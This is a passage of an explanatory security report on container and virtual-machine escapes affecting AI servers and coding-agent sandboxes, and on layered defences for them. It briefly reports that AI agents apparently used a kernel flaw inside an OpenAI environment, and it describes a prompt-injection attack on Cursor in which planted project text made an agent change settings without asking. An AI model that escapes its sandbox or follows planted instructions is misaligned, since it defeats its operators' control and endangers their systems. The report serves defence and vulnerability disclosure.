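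The runc team released fixes for the flaws in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 and in a test version of 1.4.0. Running the container as a non-root user blocks the first two flaws in the table, as does a user namespace that maps the container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs without root privileges.

The developers already knew about the weakness behind CVE-2025-52881. They had made a limited fix for an earlier version of it, CVE-2019-19921, and had publicly discussed addressing the remaining risk in future work. Other researchers reported the flaw before the developers finished a better fix.

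Each flaw scored 7.3, but Sarai warns that this score is for runc itself and would probably be much higher for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. Two similar programs, crun and youki, appeared to have the same kinds of bugs. The developers of LXC, an older container system, don't treat such escapes as security flaws unless the container uses a user namespace. They consider containers without one fundamentally insecure.

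Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, had a simpler flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE-0-2025-9074)* (2025) explains that any Linux container could reach the Docker daemon at an internal network address without logging in. The container could then control other containers and start new ones, as if someone had mounted the Docker socket in it. On Windows, some setups also let it mount the host computer's drive.

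Docker fixed this bug in version 4.44.3 on 20 August 2025. Enhanced Container Isolation, a paid feature meant to confine malicious containers, did not prevent the attack. A month later, Docker fixed another bug that had kept version 4.46.0 from enforcing that feature's restrictions on the Docker socket.

The attack on CVE-2025-9074 used ordinary web requests, and a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery. An attacker might not have needed to run code in a container. If a chat page inside the container had one of the request-forgery flaws common in AI applications, and that flaw gave the attacker enough control over the request, the attacker could have used the page to contact the daemon.

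In 2026, Docker's AI features also became a way for attackers to escape containers. Four of the six Docker Desktop flaws Docker announced between February and August concerned Model Runner, which downloads and runs language models. On a Mac, Model Runner's engines run directly on the host to use Apple's graphics hardware.

MITRE's *Docker Model Runner container-to-host code execution via MLX-LM model_file importlib loading* (2026) describes one of these flaws, CVE-2026-5843. A model's configuration could name a Python file, and one of Model Runner's engines ran that file without requiring permission or using a sandbox. Any container on the Docker network could make Model Runner download and use a malicious model. The model's code then ran on the Mac with the user's privileges.

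Another engine had almost the same problem. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5817* (2026), the engine always set the option that lets a model's own code run. Both flaws scored 8.8. Docker fixed them in April, in versions 4.68.0 and 4.71.0, but the CVE records didn't appear until 22 May.

These mistakes make model files dangerous elsewhere too, but here they could also let an intruder escape a container on a developer's Mac. The intruder didn't need to attack the isolation, because a service on the host accepted the intruder's model and ran its code. Developers who couldn't update had to turn off Model Runner or run only trusted containers. When CISA assessed CVE-2026-5843 in May, it knew of no attacks.

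### Bugs in the shared kernel

The kernel enforces every restriction on a container, so an attacker who can change the kernel's memory can remove them all. CVE-2026-53362, a bug in the kernel code that splits large IPv6 network packets, made this possible. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) explains that the code didn't check a length and could write past the end of its memory. An attacker with access to a container could use this to bypass SELinux and become root on the host.

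The attacker must be able to create a network namespace, a separate set of network connections. Ordinary users on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 can do this by first creating a user namespace, in which they count as root. This gives them access to parts of the kernel that only administrators could otherwise reach.

Starting a container in a user namespace protects the host against several runc flaws, but letting programs inside the container create new user namespaces can expose the host to kernel flaws. Docker's default system-call filter blocks the creation of new namespaces, which should prevent this attack unless the operator has turned off the filter or given the container extra privileges. Kubernetes has traditionally applied no such filter unless someone enabled it.

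Red Hat published its bulletin on 1 July 2026, released the first update the next day and had fixed all affected products by 14 July. Its temporary workaround was to turn off user namespaces, but that also stopped rootless containers from working. Operators had to update the host's kernel, since updating an image doesn't change the kernel its containers use.

In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a notice about the kernel flaw that AI agents reportedly used inside an OpenAI environment. The notice said that attack code was public but that nobody had reported real attacks. By 28 August, CISA had added the flaw to its KEV catalogue (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*). Federal agencies had until 30 August to fix it, according to SC Media.

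The Hacker News (2026) describes another kernel bug, CVE-2026-23111, in which one stray character reversed a check in the kernel's packet filter. A local user could exploit it to become root and escape a container. The kernel's developers fixed it on 5 February by deleting the character. One security company published a working attack in April, and another published a detailed guide on 8 June. By then, a host without the update was easier to attack than it had been before the fix came out.

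Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) had been in the Linux kernel for nine years when researchers disclosed it in 2026. CISA then listed it as exploited, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026–31431 to KEV*. Docker responded to the flaw by blocking the kernel's encryption interface in its default filter, so operators with an older filter didn't have that protection.

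Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by late September. Depthfirst concludes from this count that containers are no longer a security boundary.

That total overstates the danger. The kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, including fixes for hardware that a server doesn't have and for functions that a container can't use. For example, CVE-2026-72018, which the security company XBOW found using AI, can give an attacker root access, but only if the attacker has permission to administer the network, which Docker withholds from containers by default.

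Depthfirst's point about slow updates is more persuasive. Depthfirst disclosed another container escape, CVE-2026-80521, in August, and Ubuntu 26.04 still had no fix in late September. Depthfirst also warns that AI models can now write a working attack as soon as someone discloses a bug. Operators can't install a fix that the Linux distributor hasn't released, and many put off kernel updates because they usually require a restart.

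### Escapes in real attacks on AI software

The best-documented case used permissions rather than a bug in the container software. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 stole passwords and keys, but they could also spread through Kubernetes. A program in a Kubernetes cluster may hold a service account token, which lets it send requests to the cluster's control system. Upwind's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown* explains what the malware did if it found a token with enough permissions:

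1. It asked the control system for a list of every machine in the cluster.
2. It started a privileged container on each machine, with the host's disk mounted.
3. It used those containers to install a backdoor on the hosts.

Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* calls this a container escape. The attackers' code did end up on the host, as it would in an escape, but the control system was only carrying out requests that the token allowed, and a fully updated kernel would not have stopped the attack.

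LiteLLM does not need to create privileged containers to forward requests to language models. A cluster administrator could have blocked the attack by not giving LiteLLM a powerful token, or by configuring the control system to stop ordinary programs from creating privileged containers. The published analyses show what the malware was built to do but not how many clusters it took over.

Evidence that attackers use kernel flaws to escape containers is less specific to AI. In June 2026, CISA listed CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old kernel flaw, after Kaspersky mentioned that attackers had used it against container systems. SecurityWeek notes that Kaspersky named neither the attackers nor the victims, so it is unclear whether any of the victims ran AI software.

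Few reported break-ins at AI servers involve an escape, but this doesn't show that containers prevented escapes. Intruders may not have tried to escape, since the keys and computing power they usually want are available inside the container. An operator who discovered the theft also might never have checked the host for signs of an escape.

### Are containers a strong barrier?

In its reports on the NVIDIA flaws, Wiz concludes that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but it demonstrated the escapes and NVIDIA confirmed the flaws.

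To escape a container, an attacker usually has to get code into it, through a flaw in the program or a malicious image, and then use a second flaw or a careless setting to get out. CVE-2025-9074 may have been an exception, if a forged web request was enough. In most other cases, the attacker also had to meet a further condition.

| Escape | What the attacker needed | What could block it without an update |
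|---|---|---|
| Docker socket or privileged mode | Commands in a container with that setting | Removing the setting |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Someone to run a malicious image with GPU support | Switching off the hook |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 | Control of an image or its mounts | A non-root user |
| Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074 | Access to the internal address from any container | Not running untrusted containers |
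| Model Runner, CVE-2026-5843 | Access to Model Runner from any container on a Mac | Turning off Model Runner |
| Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362 | Commands in a container that could create network namespaces | Docker's default system-call filter |

The small company in the earlier example runs its workflow builder in a hardened container on a Linux server. An intruder in the builder couldn't use the Docker socket, because the company hasn't mounted it. The NVIDIA and runc attacks require a malicious image or special mounts, and the two Docker Desktop flaws don't affect a Linux server that runs only Docker's engine. The default filter should block the attack on CVE-2026-53362. The intruder would have to find a kernel flaw that the filter doesn't cover and the company hasn't fixed.

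Having to find a second flaw to escape the container is a real obstacle for attackers, although a smaller one than it was a few years ago. In 2026 they could choose from several published kernel flaws with working attack code. On a server that goes months without a kernel update, escaping the container may be easier than breaking into it.

Wiz's claim is strongest for a cloud service that runs its customers' images. Every customer can already run code in a container, so an attacker only has to escape the container to harm other customers who did nothing careless. A developer who tries strangers' images on a laptop that stores passwords takes a similar risk, and both need stronger isolation than a container alone provides.

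The small company has less reason to abandon containers, but it shouldn't keep its most valuable secrets on the same host as a program that strangers can reach. If the builder ran in a separate virtual machine, a kernel flaw in that machine wouldn't immediately expose everything else. Virtual machines have had escapes too, as iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports, but an attacker who starts in the builder's container would usually have to escape both the container and the virtual machine.

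## Do virtual machines and other stronger sandboxes hold better?

Virtual machines and similar sandboxes hold better than containers against bugs in the host's kernel, because the program inside has its own kernel and an intruder there can't reach most of those bugs. But the program still needs files, connections and keys from outside, so developers have to make openings for them. Between September and November 2026, Docker fixed several flaws in Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine. Three of them, all in these openings, could have exposed a developer's files, host sockets and API keys.

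### How gVisor, Kata Containers and microVMs work

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between a container's programs and the host's kernel. The second kernel, called Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary program, in what programmers call user space. When the sandboxed program asks to start a process or send data, Sentry does most of the work itself. A companion program, Gofer, passes on requests for files. The kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362, for example, was in Linux's code for splitting network packets, and a program under gVisor normally can't reach that code because Sentry has its own.

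gVisor's Sentry still needs the host kernel for some tasks. For this reason, *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) judges gVisor's isolation weaker than that of Kata Containers.

Kata Containers runs each container, or each group of related containers, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel needs another flaw to reach the host, usually in the program that runs the virtual machine or in one of the simulated devices it provides, such as a disk or a network card.

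A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that isolates a single workload. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, simulates only a few devices, so an attacker inside has less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own virtual machine, and calls Firecracker's design the strongest isolation that starts fast enough for that purpose. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, also uses Firecracker.

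### Speed, graphics processors and ease of use

| | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker microVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel the program uses | Sentry, with some help from the host's kernel | Its own Linux kernel | Its own Linux kernel |
| Speed | 2 to 5 milliseconds more to open a connection; about 20% to 40% overhead when reading files | Starts more slowly than Docker and uses more resources | Starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds |
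| GPU | Can pass requests to the host's NVIDIA driver | Can take over a whole GPU | Traditionally no GPU |

The gVisor figures come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare. Its agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from a model on Amazon's servers, so the extra connection time added at most 1% to the wait. The slower file access hardly mattered either, because the agents seldom had to wait for a file.

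The difference would matter more for a coding agent that builds a large program, because it reads thousands of files. *Sandlock* (2026) warns that gVisor can slow down or break build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it supports fewer programs than Docker, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

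Much of the delay from using a virtual machine comes at start-up. A few hundred milliseconds make no difference to an agent that works for an hour, but agents also run many tiny programs. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python command that runs in 50 milliseconds, when starting a new virtual machine would take several times as long. *Sandlock* proposes confining such commands with Linux's own features instead, with a target start-up time of under 10 milliseconds. The commands would still share the host's kernel, so the exposure to kernel bugs would remain.

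None of these speed figures covers GPU work. gVisor lets a sandboxed program reach the host's graphics driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel, so a bug in the driver could still expose the host. A virtual machine can avoid sharing the driver by taking over a whole GPU, but then other sandboxes normally can't use that GPU. Strong isolation is therefore easier for a coding agent or a workflow builder, which can send requests to a model elsewhere, than for an inference engine. Docker made a similar trade-off with Model Runner on Macs.

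For coding agents, a virtual machine can be more convenient than a hardened container. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget (*NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*) that agents "break the container model" because the first thing they do is install packages, change files and start databases. A hardened container's read-only files and dropped permissions interfere with these tasks. In a virtual machine, the agent can have administrator rights without having them on the host.

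*SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents using 23 tests of what a developer can do in them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 tests each, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the tests themselves, and they point out that the products have different purposes. Microsandbox and SmolVM, for instance, are mainly for programmers who build their own agents. Still, the results show that a microVM can support most of the everyday work in these tests.

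### What a count of 37 Docker CVEs can show

In their April 2026 paper on ClawLess, Lu and colleagues count 37 CVEs for Docker in ten years, five of them with severity scores above 9.0, and only one for user-space kernels such as gVisor. They rate Docker containers low on security and gVisor and Kata Containers high. Only confidential containers, which use special hardware to keep out even the software that runs the virtual machine, get the highest rating. Lu and colleagues prefer user-space kernels overall because they think virtual machines make it harder for an agent to work with the host. They did not test any of this, and the comparison supports their own design, which is built around a user-space kernel.

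The count shows that researchers have repeatedly found serious bugs in Docker, but it is a poor measure of how likely an attacker is to escape from a container. One reason is that it comes from a database page for the product named Docker. The page leaves out flaws in runc, NVIDIA's toolkit and the Linux kernel, which are listed under their own product names, even though attackers can use them to escape from Docker containers.

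Lu and colleagues also don't say how many of the 37 flaws were escapes. Docker's own security announcements for 2025 include three problems that don't let a program out of its container: a faulty Windows installer, log files that contained secrets, and a company rule on image sources that the software did not enforce.

Docker also has far more users than gVisor, which gives researchers more reason to look for its bugs. Vulnerability counts depend on this attention, as Docker Sandboxes shows. By mid-November, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* page listed 12 vulnerabilities for 2026, about a third of Docker's ten-year total. The product was new and 2026 was a year of record bug-hunting, so the count doesn't mean that virtual machines are weaker than containers. One of the 12, CVE-2026-17106, was in a shared library, and Docker also announced it as a flaw in Docker Desktop, so one bug can count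 toward two products' totals.

It is better to compare the designs by what an attacker has to do to escape each one. A single kernel bug can be enough to escape from a container, but it normally isn't enough to escape from a virtual machine.

### What Docker Sandboxes keeps out and lets in

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, its own files and a network connection that blocks everything the user hasn't allowed. The Japanese @IT article *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* summarises Docker's explanation of how this would limit an attack on the code editor Cursor (CVE-2026-22708). In that attack, text planted in a project made the agent change a setting without asking, and a harmless command that the developer then approved ran the attacker's code. The attack would still work in a sandbox, but the code would not find the developer's login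 keys, because the home folder is outside the virtual machine, and it would have trouble sending data out.

Docker also made several openings on purpose:

- The project folder is shared with the host by default, and changes in the sandbox appear on the host at once. An altered build script is therefore as dangerous as it is in a folder mounted in a container.
- Code in the sandbox can use the developer's login keys for other servers while it runs, though it can't copy them.
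- Sandboxes share a store of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. A skill that one agent alters can influence an agent in another sandbox.
- A program on the host adds the developer's API keys to outgoing requests, so the keys themselves never enter the sandbox.

### CVE-2026-77179: the shared folder

The most severe of the three flaws was in the service that shares the project folder on Macs. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) explains how it worked:

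1. The virtual machine had no direct access to the Mac's disk. A service on the Mac opened project files on its behalf and stored their paths.
2. If a program in the sandbox had removed a file, the service could later try to reopen it from the stored path.
3. Malicious code could by then have replaced a folder on that path with a symbolic link to another part of the disk.
4. The service followed the link and opened a file outside the project, with the rights of the Mac account that ran the virtual machine.

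An attacker could read or change the user's other files this way and, according to Docker, possibly run code on the Mac. Docker had said in its documentation since March that the product did not follow links out of the project folder.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and affected versions from 0.28.0 until 0.42.0, which Docker released on 7 September 2026. The attacker first needed malicious code in the sandbox, but that is a weak precondition, since people use the product because they expect an agent to run bad code sooner or later.

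### CVE-2026-79994: host sockets

Version 0.42.0 also fixed a flaw in the relay that connects a sandbox to sockets on the host. The relay was supposed to allow only sockets inside the project folder. It checked a socket's path, then used the same path to connect. If malicious code replaced a folder on the path with a link after the check but before the connection, the relay connected to a socket elsewhere on the host. NVIDIA's container toolkit had the same kind of gap between check and use.

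The flaw has a severity score of 8.7, but the harm depended on which programs were listening on the host. Access to the Docker daemon's socket could give an attacker control of the host, while a music player's socket would be of little use. The flaw affected versions from 0.37.0, and Docker's notice did not limit it to Macs.

For both flaws, Docker recommended that users who couldn't update use clone mode and not share any additional folders that the sandbox could change. Clone mode, which works only for projects that use Git, gives the agent its own copy of the project instead of the live folder.

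### CVE-2026-136998: the redirected key

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found a way to steal API keys from Docker Sandboxes without escaping from the virtual machine. The agent's requests carry a placeholder where the key should be, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key as the request goes out. A kit, which is a packaged configuration for an agent, names the servers that should receive the key. Many kits come from third parties. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), an attack would go like this:

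1. A developer installed a kit and agreed that it could use their Anthropic key with Anthropic's server. Docker Sandboxes recorded the service and the approved server.
2. The kit's publisher, or someone who had taken over the kit, released an update that named a different server.
3. When the developer next created a sandbox, the software checked only that an approval for Anthropic existed. It never read the list of approved servers, so it didn't ask again.
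4. The proxy sent the real key to the attacker's server.

Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server. The approval remained in force after the user deleted the sandbox, and the log recorded an allowed connection but not that it had carried a key. By default, all sandboxes on a computer share the same stored keys, so a thief would get the key they all used. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists 13 services whose integrations relied on the faulty code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, but Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration.

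Version 0.43.0 introduced the bug along with the system for approving kits. Docker released that version on 15 September, the same day it announced the folder and socket flaws. Developers who responded by installing the newest version were safe from those two flaws but exposed to this bug until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November.

Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to the servers that the developer approved. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, adds that the new version ignores any approval without a recorded server. Updating doesn't protect a key that was already stolen. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. The sandbox's log wouldn't have shown the theft, so the provider's billing and usage records are a better place to look. Anyone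 who used a third-party kit that autumn might reasonably replace their keys even if they find no suspicious activity.

The flaw has had four severity scores. Kennedy first gave it 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1, treating it as an attack over the network, then lowered the score to 8.2 because the developer fetches the malicious kit as a file and the attacker doesn't connect to anything. Under version 4.0, Kennedy's score is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6, because they disagree over whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That account is most of what a developer stands to lose. A stolen GitHub token, for example, may let a thief change the developer's code.

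By early December 2026, nobody had reported attacks using any of the three flaws. CISA's assessments also recorded no exploitation of the folder and socket flaws. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody exploited the key flaw, because a victim would have had little chance of noticing.

### Where the barrier was weak

The three attacks went through a shared folder, a relay for sockets and a proxy for keys, all of which Docker had provided on purpose. Most of the product's other flaws in 2026 were similar.

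| Opening | Flaws | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | CVE-2026-77179, CVE-2026-18171, CVE-2026-103916, CVE-2026-121614, CVE-2026-17106 | Links led outside the permitted folder; folders shared as read-only stayed writable; a project's Git settings could start a program on the host |
| Sockets and ports | CVE-2026-79994, CVE-2026-126330 | The relay reached other sockets; a port that the user had closed could open again |
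| Credentials | CVE-2026-136998, CVE-2026-105452, CVE-2026-105570 | Keys went to unapproved servers; requests could run under an attacker's account; login tokens could enter the sandbox |
| Network rules | CVE-2026-12039, CVE-2026-12539 | Address lookups and network test messages could carry data past the list of approved destinations |
| None of these | CVE-2026-126329 | Another user of the computer could gain administrator rights if someone started the product with unsafe settings |

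None of these 13 records describes a failure of the processor features that keep a virtual machine's memory apart from the host's. This is some evidence that the core of the barrier is harder to break than its openings, although researchers may also have tested the openings more because they are easier to test. The core can fail too, as the PwnEscape attack on Firecracker showed.

Kata Containers had the same weak point. In one configuration, its file-sharing service ran on the host as root with its own restrictions turned off, a flaw that scored 9.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) explains that an attacker with root rights in the virtual machine could send requests directly to this service, create links in sensitive places on the host and eventually run code there as root.

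A second Kata flaw, CVE-2026-44210, came from default settings. Anyone allowed to start a container could pass extra options to the file-sharing service and make it share the host's entire disk, according to GCVE (2026). GitHub scored this flaw 5.8 under CVSS 4.0, while the NVD scored it 9.9 under CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0 rates harm to the faulty product separately from harm to other systems, and GitHub put all the harm in the second category. An operator who prioritized updates by GitHub's score alone could have delayed the fix for a full escape. Kata 3.31.0 fixes both flaws.

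Developers can narrow these openings. *Tracekit Box* describes a system that decides on each changed file separately before writing it back to the host, and that lets the agent use credentials it never holds. Clone mode in Docker Sandboxes also separates the agent's work from the original project, but CVE-2026-121614 could still affect its users. If an agent working in the live folder had altered the project's Git settings, later collecting work from a clone could start the attacker's program on the host.

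Suppose the small company from the earlier example moved its workflow builder from the hardened container to a microVM. An intruder could no longer use a flaw in the Linux kernel to get from the builder to the host. But the intruder could still read the project folder, spend money with the substitute key and query the customer database, because the builder would need the same access as before.

### A layered design for Kubernetes

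In Narasimha's October 2026 design for agents on Kubernetes, the sandbox is one of seven layers, each of which must work even if an attacker controls the agent.

| Layer | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent has its own account with short-lived credentials |
| Authorisation | The cluster refuses forbidden changes even if the account is valid |
| Execution isolation | Code that an agent writes runs under gVisor or Kata, in a sandbox that lasts for one session |
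| Network | Programs can connect only to approved destinations |
| Tool control | A gateway checks every tool request and its contents |
| Data and secrets | The tools hold the passwords, and the agent never sees them |
| Detection | Monitoring software stops suspicious programs and alerts the staff |

On top of these layers, people approve risky actions, and each agent has a budget for the changes it may make.

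In one of Narasimha's examples, an attacker gets an agent to write a script that looks for the cluster's credentials and then attacks the kernel. The sandbox contains no credentials, and the monitoring software kills the script when it looks for them. An attack on the host's kernel would have to get through gVisor or Kata first, and the sandbox has no network connection for fetching more tools or sending out results.

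Narasimha accepts that a bug in gVisor or Kata could still let the attacker out. For both Kata flaws, though, an ordinary setting outside the virtual machine's own barrier would have made escape harder. Exploiting CVE-2026-47243 required root rights in the virtual machine, but the design runs code as an ordinary user, so the attacker would have needed another bug to become root. Exploiting CVE-2026-44210 required permission to start containers, which the design doesn't give to sandboxes.

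The type of sandbox depends on the cloud provider. Google offers gVisor as a managed service and keeps sandboxes ready, so an agent gets one in under a second. Microsoft offers Kata. Lu and colleagues thought virtual machines needed too many privileges to be practical in the cloud, but Microsoft largely removes that obstacle by managing them for the customer. Amazon's Kubernetes service had no managed equivalent in late 2026, so customers had to install and update gVisor or Kata themselves.

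The design is a proposal that Narasimha has assessed only on paper, by matching ten kinds of threat to the layers and working through four imagined attacks. The paper also proposes future experiments, including one in which testers switch off the upper layers and check whether a lower one stops the attack alone. That test matters because a control can exist in a design and do nothing in practice, as happened in Docker Sandboxes, where the software never read the list of approved servers for each key.
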